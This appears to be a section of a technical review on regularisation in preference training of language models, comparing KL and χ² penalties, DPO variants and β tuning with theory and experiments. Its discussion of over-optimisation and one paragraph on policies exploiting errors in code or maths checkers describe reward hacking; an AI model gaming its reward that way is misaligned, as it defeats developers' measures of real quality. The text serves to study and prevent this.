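Penalising a policy for moving away from the data gives up some possible improvement but reduces reward errors on answers missing from the data. The theory of offline reinforcement learning describes how the best penalty depends on the data, and it suggests that KL divergence is a poor measure of the risk of such errors.

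### How far a reward estimate carries over

Suppose that a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on answers sampled from the reference model. Another policy gives the same answers with different probabilities, so its average error may be larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that error is at most

ε √Cov(π),  where Cov(π) = E over y from π of [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Theorists call Cov(π) a coverage or concentrability coefficient. It is 1 for the reference and grows as the policy favours answers the reference rarely gives. In the earlier example, where the reference assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C, the coefficient is 1.34 for the best policy at β = 1, 2 for a policy that always answers A, and 5 for one that always answers C.

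Very rare answers make it much larger. Suppose the reference gives one answer once in 10,000 tries, and the learned reward overrates that answer by 10 points but is exact on all others. The error ε is then 0.1. A policy that always gives this answer has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, so the bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10 points, which is exactly how much the learned reward overrates the policy. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 9.2 nats, within the range that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

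*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the identity Cov(π) = 1 + 2χ², where the χ² divergence is defined as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. The χ² divergence therefore tracks how much of a reward's accuracy remains when the policy changes.

### Covering one good policy or every policy

Suppose we have n comparisons and want to know how far the trained policy might fall short of some good policy π*. Leaving out constants and the complexity of the model, guarantees come in two forms:

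- √(max Cov(π) / n), where the maximum runs over every policy the model can express
- √(Cov(π*) / n), which depends only on the good policy

If the coefficient is 2 for the good policy and 1,000,000 for the worst expressible policy, the all-policy guarantee requires 500,000 times as much data as the single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that PPO and DPO have only the all-policy guarantee, at least for simple linear policies.

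The single-policy form usually requires pessimism, which means judging each option by the low end of its plausible rewards. If one answer has an estimated reward of 1 ± 0.1 and another has 1.5 ± 2, a pessimistic learner compares 0.9 with −0.5 and picks the first. This learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. It also cannot be much worse than the reference, because the reference covers itself perfectly.

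A penalty acts like pessimism if it grows where the reward estimates are uncertain. For a χ² penalty with weight β, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall by a quantity of order

ε √Cov(π*) + β Cov(π*) + ε²/β.

The second term is the reward the policy gives up because of the penalty, and the third is the loss from over-optimisation. If Cov(π*) is 4 and ε² is 0.01, both terms are 0.2 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.5 they are 2 and 0.02, and at β = 0.005 they are 0.02 and 2. Stronger regularisation therefore helps until the two terms are equal, at β = ε/√Cov(π*), and hurts beyond that. Since ε² shrinks as 1/n, a hundred times as much data lowers the best β tenfold.

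This argument supports a strong penalty when labels are few or noisy. A developer can't use it to choose β, because Cov(π*) depends on a policy that nobody has found yet. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from data.

### Why KL may be too weak

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio z = π/π_ref. Suppose a policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the reference gives it once in 2.2 million tries. The ratio is 22,000 and the coverage coefficient is at least 220, yet the KL divergence can be as low as 0.09 nats.

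Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The reward that corresponds to a given best policy is then

r(x, y) = β φ(z) + a constant for each prompt,  where φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z in place of φ(z). The table shows the ratios that the two formulas allow at β = 1, ignoring the constant.

| Reward | Ratio under KL | Ratio under χPO |
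|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 12.3 | 220,000 | 10 |

Both formulas lower the probability of bad answers by almost the same factor, but they differ in how far they raise the probability of an answer that looks good. For rewards between 0 and R, the largest possible ratio of the new probability to the reference probability is of order exp(R/β) under KL and 1 + R/β under χPO. A reward error therefore does far more damage under KL when β is small.

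Huang and colleagues give an example with n comparisons and four possible answers. A safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two rare answers have a probability of 1/(2n) each. One has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the learner is not told which. A fourth answer, also with a reward of 0, takes the remaining probability. With n = 100, the dataset contains neither rare answer about 13% of the time, and the learner may then estimate the worthless one's reward as 1.

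| β | DPO: safe answer | DPO: overrated answer | χPO: safe answer | χPO: overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 93% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 78% | 2% |
| 1 | 62% | 1% | 56% | 1% |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 stops DPO from collapsing, so a stronger KL penalty protects against this error. Raising it to 1 loses much of the gain, because the policy moves back towards a reference that gives the safe answer only half the time. χPO doesn't collapse at small β, and its best result is better than DPO's. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/log n at any β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n.

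### What χPO guarantees

χPO changes one line of DPO. It minimises

L = −E[log σ(clip(β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l)))],

where z_w and z_l are the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, and the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. The log z term has to stay because a pure χ² penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the reward formula no longer holds. Any positive weight on it gives the same guarantee.

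The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall against a policy π* is at most of order

V e^(2R) √(Cov(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where |Π| is the number of policies the model can express and β is tuned for π*. With no knowledge of Cov(π*), a β proportional to 1/√n gives a similar bound with Cov(π*) outside the square root. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
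- Both answers in every pair come from the reference model.
- The model can express the best policy under the combined penalty.
- For every policy the model can express, the implicit rewards of any two answers to a prompt differ by at most V.

The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound is useful for seeing how the error scales but not for estimating its size. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model itself. They also prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which can include cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

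The result depends heavily on the last assumption. χPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on recorded pairs, so it cannot by itself stop a flexible model from raising the probability of an answer that is missing from the data. The limit V rules out policies that do so. Huang and colleagues argue that the best policy obeys the limit, so one could in principle discard the policies that break it, and that developers can control V by clipping. But the clip in the loss applies only to recorded pairs, so developers still need to sample from the trained model and check its ratios.

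#### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are averages over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO is much more robust to a small β and to long training, although it too lost 8 points by the fourth epoch at β = 0.05. It also stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularisation overall rather than from the kind of regularisation. A comparison at equal KL would separate these explanations better. The DPO column also provides some of the clearest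 evidence for a stronger KL penalty, because a tenfold increase in β raised the one-epoch win rate from 14.7% to 55.8%.

Two results described earlier fit this pattern. A χ² penalty prevented over-optimisation in the 2025 importance-sampling study, and the more stable regression methods in Xu and colleagues' tests implicitly include one.

#### A more favourable result for KL

KL does better in theory if the learner adds pessimism separately. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the learned reward before applying the KL penalty. They measure success by the penalised objective instead of the true reward. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times for the unpenalised objective. The data only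 have to cover the best policy, and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable for KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reaches the same rate for KL with its two distributions swapped.

For penalties that curve more sharply, including χ², Zhao and colleagues get this rate without pessimism or a coverage condition. This isn't decisive evidence for χ², because the rate is measured on the penalised objective, which favours cautious penalties. That objective already subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference, so a policy can come close to its maximum and still miss much of the reward that people care about.

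### Why online methods need less coverage

Another weakness of DPO is that, unlike RLHF, it never measures KL on the policy's own answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO therefore has no guaranteed limit on the policy's KL divergence, while RLHF does. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the best RLHF policy is at most 2R/β, which is 20 nats when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

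Their counterexample needs only a small reward error. Suppose the reference gives two answers 50% each and never gives a third. Both answers have a true reward of zero, but DPO learns an implicit reward of −0.01 for each. At β = 0.1, each log-ratio is −0.1, so the two probabilities fall to 45.2% and the third answer gets the remaining 9.5%. At β = 1, the third answer gets 1%. For a given reward error, a larger β moves less probability to the third answer, but still moves some. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference never gives the third answer. In a real language model, it would be finite but could be very large.

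Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall is at most of order C_all · ε and RLHF's is at most of order C_near · ε. C_all is the largest probability ratio any policy can reach, and C_near is the largest among policies within 2R/β nats of the reference in KL divergence. Raising β in RLHF shrinks this set of policies and so reduces the coverage the data must provide. They conjecture that RLHF still cannot achieve the single-policy guarantee, since a policy can have a very large ratio even when its KL divergence from the reference is small.

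Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers from the current policy. The fresh answers need no labels. They tested it on Reddit summaries with Pythia and on general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL in nats | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
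| Pythia 2.8B, KL in nats | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO did and won more often, which is direct evidence that DPO benefits from an added penalty on its own samples. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, HyPO only recovered what DPO had lost from the starting model's score of 8.10. It also did worse than published PPO results on the summaries.

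Coverage may be only part of the reason online methods do better. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects and labels new answers. The experiments showed that much of its advantage came from the explicit preference model that labels the answers. An offline method that distils such a model into the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. If that result holds widely, a better reward model can make up for some of the missing online data.

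### When no KL penalty is strong enough

The bounds above assume that reward errors have a limited size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where a few answers have enormous errors. Their result applies when the reward of the reference model's answers is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

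Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the reference policy's chance were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

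In the heavy-tailed case, multiplying β by 100 or 1,000 gives no protection, because the policy can choose a more extreme answer that incurs an even smaller KL penalty. If the extreme scores are errors, the true quality of the policy's answers returns to that of the reference model. A χ² penalty would help because it rises as the KL divergence approaches zero: this policy's coverage coefficient is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000. This protection requires the reward to have finite variance under the reference model.

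Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without bound as β falls to zero. This is almost the opposite of the common belief about regularisation. They accept that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the result does not justify removing the penalty.

They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat, the larger model's scores were roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, its results were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points, so the search found no way to gain much reward while staying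 close to Llama. This is reassuring for those two models, but the search may have missed better strings.

DPO's implicit reward r cannot have a heavy upper tail when responses are sampled from the reference policy. The average of exp(r/β) over those responses is always 1, so the probability that r exceeds t is at most e^(−t/β). Heavy tails are mainly a concern for explicit reward models, and developers can remove them by capping the score.

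### Supervised loss as pessimism

Many developers add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this loss from pessimism in three steps:

1. For each policy, find the reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy the smallest lead over a baseline policy.
2. Choose the policy that does best against its own worst-case reward, minus a KL penalty.
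3. Swap the order of the two searches. For a fixed reward, the best policy has the known formula, and the problem becomes a single loss.

With the preferred answers as the baseline, that loss is

L = L_DPO − ηβ E[log π(y_w|x)],

where η sets the strength of the pessimism. They call the method regularised preference optimisation.

If the only comparison prefers A to B, the DPO loss is equally low for a policy that always answers A and for one that answers A half the time and an unseen answer, C, the other half. The supervised term, which is lowest when A has all the probability, favours the first policy. Liu and colleagues point out that changing β only rescales the gradient from a pair, while the supervised term changes its direction. The term also directly opposes the fall in the preferred answer's probability, which may be why it prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

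This is a single-policy guarantee and applies to the true reward. It holds with β set to 1/√n and η shrinking at the same rate, so in this theory too, regularisation should weaken as data accumulate. Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models.

Huang and colleagues object to the third step. Swapping the searches is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two members, but neural networks of a fixed size do not satisfy this condition. In their two-prompt example, the two candidate policies have the same DPO loss and the same supervised loss, so the extra term does not favour either policy and the guarantee fails. However, the example allows only two policies. A flexible model could lower the supervised loss by moving probability from unseen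 answers to recorded ones, so the practical case for the term remains largely intact even without the general guarantee.

### Training without a reference model

If staying near a reference were essential, methods that ignore it should do badly. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, has no reference model in its loss:

L = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)].

It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and sets a target lead of γ. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned versions of both methods. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

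| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.0% | 43.5% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| Same, other dataset | 46.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 21.8% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.4% | 32.8% | 19.1% | 20.8% |

SimPO won every comparison. Some of its lead over DPO may come from having two coefficients to tune instead of one, and Jang and colleagues found SimPO's results highly sensitive to γ. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gap on Arena-Hard (30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO). Even if SimPO only matched DPO, we could conclude that good chat scores do not require a reference term in the loss.

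SimPO has a hidden reference. When γ is zero, its loss equals a length-averaged DPO loss whose reference gives every token the same probability, because that reference shifts both answers' average log-probabilities by the same constant, which cancels. Raising β therefore brings the two averages closer together at the optimum, but does not tend to keep the policy near its starting model.

How far a SimPO run drifts depends mainly on where it starts, the learning rate and when it stops. The gradient also fades as the preferred answer's lead grows, but slowly. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight on a pair falls from 0.73 at no lead to 0.05 at a lead of 2 nats per token, which is 400 nats for answers of 200 tokens. These limits can be enough for a short run on a well-tuned model, but they do little to limit drift in a long one. Some methods also fail without their regulariser, as Inverse Preference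 Learning did when its squared penalty was removed.

Jang and colleagues also question the choice of reference, since a penalty that ties the policy to a mediocre model limits how good the policy can become. Their method, IRPO, penalises distance from the unknown policy that generated the preferred answers, and trains a classifier to estimate the necessary probability ratios. On Mistral 7B Instruct, its ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 38.1%, compared with 22.7% for DPO, but its length-controlled rate was only 28.1%, compared with 25.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the gain.

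There is also some evidence that regularising towards an older model helps. In self-play training, each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, so drift can accumulate. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) added a second KL penalty towards the original model, which is equivalent to using a weighted geometric average of the two models as the reference. This helped Gemma 2B on some tasks.

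### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Since 2025, many developers who train reasoning models on maths or code have removed the KL penalty. In these runs a program checks each answer, so the reward does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference. If the checker is perfect, ε is zero in the bound for the χ² penalty and the over-optimisation term disappears. Only the loss caused by the penalty itself remains, so the best β is as small as possible. The same theory implies a strong penalty when the reward is learned from scarce human labels.

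Several other things limit drift in these runs. The policy trains on its own fresh answers, so a harmful change soon lowers its score. The reward is usually 0 or 1, which rules out heavy tails. In methods such as GRPO, a prompt stops contributing once all its sampled answers score the same. PPO-style clipping also restricts how much each batch can change the policy. A*-PO trained with a β of only 0.001 and still finished closer to its base model than PPO, GRPO or REBEL.

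The argument depends on the checker being accurate. If tests for a program miss a class of bugs, or a maths checker accepts a lucky guess, ε is no longer zero and the policy can learn to exploit the errors in the reward. Checking only the final answer also lets the language and readability of the reasoning change. A KL penalty would slow such changes, but it would also slow the useful ones.

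## Choosing and monitoring the regularisation strength

The best β depends on how well the data cover a good policy, which nobody knows before training, so developers have to find β by experiment. They need to choose the reference policy before tuning β, because the effect of any given β depends on the reference.

### Choosing the reference

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested whether a stronger model makes a better reference than the usual copy of the starting model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, on UltraFeedback with different references. Before training, the models scored 7.6 and 8.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the best score for each combination of model and reference.

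| Starting model | Reference | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Itself | 0.01 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1 | 20.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.01 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Itself | 0.02 | 10.5 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1 | 7.9 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference model helped in two of the four cases. In those two, the best β was 1, at least 50 times larger than when the reference was a copy of the model itself. This is probably because a margin of zero now means that the policy separates the two answers as widely as the stronger model does. A large β would then pull the policy towards that model instead of holding it near a weaker one.

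Tulu 2 produced degenerate text at every β of 0.1 or less when Mistral was the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference needs to resemble the trained model in its architecture or training data, but four combinations are thin evidence for a rule. The best result in the table is also less impressive given that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6 without any further training. A developer who has a stronger model should first consider training that model instead. The starting model is therefore the safer default reference.

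### Checking the data against the reference

The penalty is most useful when the dataset's answers resemble those the reference model would generate. To check this, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probability per token for the answers in a few hundred pairs, and for answers it generates to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers have far lower log-probabilities, they probably came from a very different model or writer.

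Two common remedies are to fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers first and to make new pairs. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used both, in different experiments. For the new pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst.

The same inspection should cover the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. It should also cover pairs that the model represents as nearly identical, because these can cause harmful displacement. Labelling some pairs several times shows how often people disagree, and therefore whether the ideal margins are finite.

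A β that suits one dataset may not suit another. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where both answers are often reasonable. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with ones from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, the two answers in each pair became easier to tell apart, and a larger β raised the win rate instead. A small β lets margins grow furthest when labels are nearly unanimous, as they are for easy pairs.

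### Sweeping β and the learning rate together

With AdamW, the size of early updates depends mainly on the learning rate, while β determines the margin at which a pair's gradient fades. A low learning rate can therefore make all values of β look the same, and a high one can make small values look worse than they would at a lower rate.

A reasonable first sweep covers three or four values of β, each about three times the last (such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3), at two learning rates that differ by a factor of about four. The studies in this section mostly used learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ when training all the parameters of a language model with DPO. The data, batch size and number of epochs should stay the same throughout. If the best run lies at the edge of the grid, the sweep should continue in that direction.

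### Saving and comparing checkpoints

A run's performance can peak well before the end of the first epoch, so developers should save checkpoints during that epoch. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints are usually enough to reveal a peak. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so some of the low scores in their sweep may reflect a poor choice of checkpoint as well as a poor β.

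For each checkpoint, the policy should answer several hundred held-out prompts. Two measurements then matter most:

- KL divergence from the reference, estimated from these answers. Sampling should use a temperature of 1 and no truncation, because other settings draw answers from a different distribution. It helps to record the KL both per answer and per token, since answers change length during training.
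- Quality, which is usually a win rate against a fixed set of answers. The judge should see the two answers in random order, and the developer should check whether the winner is simply longer.

A plot of quality against KL from the reference policy, with one curve per run, shows the effect of β. If the curves for two values of β overlap, β has only changed how fast or how far the policy moves. If one curve is higher, that value of β gives better answers at the same KL.

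With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A sweep of six runs with ten checkpoints each has 60 candidates. If all 60 were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the highest measured win rate would appear about 5 points better than it was. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on prompts not used to choose it.

### What to log

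Hugging Face's TRL library logs the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`. The average difference between them is `rewards/margins`, and `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. The rewards and margins are already multiplied by β, so a developer should divide them by β before comparing runs with different β.

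The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are also worth recording separately, because the margin can grow while both fall. The offline DPO loss never samples from the policy, so a separate evaluation is needed to measure KL on the policy's own answers, along with their length and quality.

| Problem | What the measurements show | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Log-ratio margin and KL stay near zero | A higher learning rate or longer training |
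| Over-optimisation | KL and reward margin rise while quality falls | An earlier checkpoint, then a larger β or lower learning rate |
| Harmful displacement | Both log-probabilities fall and the policy starts giving a different kind of answer | Removing near-identical pairs or adding a supervised loss |
| Length bias | Answers grow longer and more of them reach the token limit | A length correction |
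| Memorised labels | Training accuracy nears 100% while held-out accuracy stalls | Fewer epochs |

A high ranking accuracy does not show that a training run is going well. Liu and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly, using each model as its own reference.

| β | Mistral accuracy | Mistral score | Tulu 2 accuracy | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 14.0 | 77.3% | 9.4 |
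| 0.05 | 74.4% | 13.3 | 77.8% | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 16.1 | 76.6% | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 16.3 | 75.8% | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 12.4 | 75.0% | Degenerate |

Mistral's accuracy was highest at the β where its score was lowest, and Tulu 2 still ranked 75% of pairs correctly when its text was degenerate. Ranking the answers by the policy's own probability, without the reference, gave no better warning, since accuracy by this measure rose from 50% to 70% for Mistral and from 46% to 68% for Tulu 2 as β fell.

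Individual tokens gave a clearer sign of trouble, as a few had very different probabilities at small β than under the reference model. Of the common tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, training suppressed the end-of-text marker most, and more strongly as β fell. Even at the best β for Mistral, answers were about 75% longer than before training. A penalty on whole answers can miss an extreme change in one token, so the average log-ratio of the end-of-text marker is worth logging.

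### Why recent sweeps disagree

Three studies appear to give conflicting advice about β. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on a fixed dataset. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO, in which a judge model labels new answers from the current policy. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) trained a small network to decide which documents to read before ruling on a health insurance request.

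| Study | β tested | Best β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutulescu and colleagues | 0.002 to 0.2 | About 0.02 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Sharifullin and colleagues | 0.5 to 3 | 3 | 10⁻⁴ |

#### A collapse below β = 0.02

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 tests of maths, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Standard DPO did best near β = 0.02, declined sharply at smaller values and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. They used a learning rate five times that of their main DPO baseline. A lower rate might have moved the collapse to a smaller β, but they did not test this.

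Their own method, GAW-PO, did not collapse. It weights each token of the rejected answer, giving less weight to tokens when penalising them would work against learning the preferred answers. The formula keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73. At β = 0.002, the average score was 47.8 with these weights, 45.7 when every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, and 44.5 with random weights. The starting model scored 39.9.

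Halving the weight on rejected answers therefore prevented the collapse with β unchanged. The equal-weight version resembles Contrastive Preference Learning's conservative weighting, which suggests that a small β is dangerous in standard DPO partly because the loss lets both answers' probabilities fall together.

#### Steady gains down to β = 0.002

Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter "gold" model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories on the Elo scale used in chess. The highest gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, with corresponding smoothed KL estimates of 0.061 and 0.887. The rating did not rise with every reduction in β, since β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

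A small β can do less harm in online training because the judge keeps assessing the policy's new answers. The short runs may also explain the result. At β = 0.1 the policy had barely moved from the reference, and its rating reached a new high of about 378 at the last evaluation, step 260. In longer runs from the same study, 4-billion-parameter policies peaked around step 320 with one kind of judge and step 420 with another. The sweep therefore shows which β gives the fastest early improvement, but it may have ended too soon to show a later decline.

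The gold rating also misses some kinds of damage. In one of the study's main runs, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. A human reader would notice the repetition at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time may not.

#### Better results at β = 3

Sharifullin and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 79.5% to 85.5% and then 92% as β increased from 0.5 to 1 and then 3. They attribute this to a stronger KL constraint. However, the runs with higher β also trained for longer (500, 1,000 and 2,000 epochs respectively), so longer training could explain some or all of the gain.

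The reference policy was already good at the task. The team trained it to imitate the recorded decisions, and a separate network trained by imitation alone also scored 92%. Staying close to such a policy preserves its accuracy. DPO did improve efficiency. The β = 3 policy took 10.6 steps per case, compared with 20 for the imitation policy. Each pair compared actions taken in two different states, so the value terms in DPO's derivation may not cancel, and β may not have its usual meaning here.

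The three results are compatible if lowering β helps until the policy has moved far enough from the reference policy, and hurts after that. Comparing the results on a common KL scale would test this explanation, but only the online study reports KL values for its sweep.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A model's win rate may not show that it has become more confident in its mistakes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

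| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| β = 0.1 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

All three measures got worse as β fell, which supports stronger regularisation, but the differences are small. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.05 added 106 confident errors, equal to about 0.5% of the questions. Most of the model's overconfidence was present before DPO began.

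Training for longer did much more harm. In a ten-epoch experiment, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first epoch to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. If factual reliability matters, limiting the number of epochs will probably help more than modestly increasing β.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the reward margin βΔ, so that a pair's gradient becomes zero once its margin reaches the limit. The limit is lower for prompts where the reference model is less certain how to begin its answer. After eight epochs, this version made 1,559 confident errors and kept its accuracy at 47.6%.

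### Adjusting β during training

Since the best β depends on the pairs, Wu and colleagues recalculate it for every batch:

β_batch = β₀ [1 + c(M − M₀)].

Here β₀ is the usual fixed value, M is the batch's average implicit-reward margin, M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and c, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the adjustment. If β₀ is 0.1, c is 0.5 and M₀ is 0.5, a batch with an average margin of 1.5 gets a β of 0.15, and one with an average margin of −0.5 gets 0.05. The method also randomly drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are far from the running average.

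On Anthropic's dialogue data, the full method raised win rates from 26% to 30% for Pythia 410M, from 43% to 49% for Pythia 1.4B and from 52% to 57% for Pythia 2.8B. Adjusting β without filtering added only about 1 point for the two smaller models. Ordinary DPO used a fixed β of 0.1 in this comparison, but smaller values did better in the team's own tests on the same data, so a better fixed β might have achieved some of the gain.

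Setting a separate β for each pair worked badly. When 40% of the data was easy pairs, ordinary DPO won 29% of comparisons, DPO with β set per batch won 35%, and DPO with β set per pair won 17%. Pairs with unusual margins received extreme values of β, which made their margins even more extreme.

In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) proposes DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts β at two speeds. A fast loop temporarily raises β for batches with uncertain preferences, and a slow loop uses a smoothed KL measurement to control drift. Chai reports consistent improvements over fixed, scheduled and other adaptive values of β.

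The fast loop moves β in roughly the opposite direction to Wu and colleagues' method, which lowers it when the two answers have similar implicit rewards. Chai also describes a high β as a cause of excessive drift, which is true of early updates under plain gradient descent but not of the optimum. Before automating β, it is useful to check which way it moves KL in the runs concerned, because a controller designed for the wrong direction will make drift worse. For now, a fixed β from a careful sweep is easier to interpret, and there is no clear evidence that either method does better.

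### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues keep β fixed and move the reference, which they call a trust-region approach. Their hard update copies the current policy into the reference after a set number of steps. Their soft update mixes the two models' parameters after every step:

new reference = w × policy + (1 − w) × old reference.

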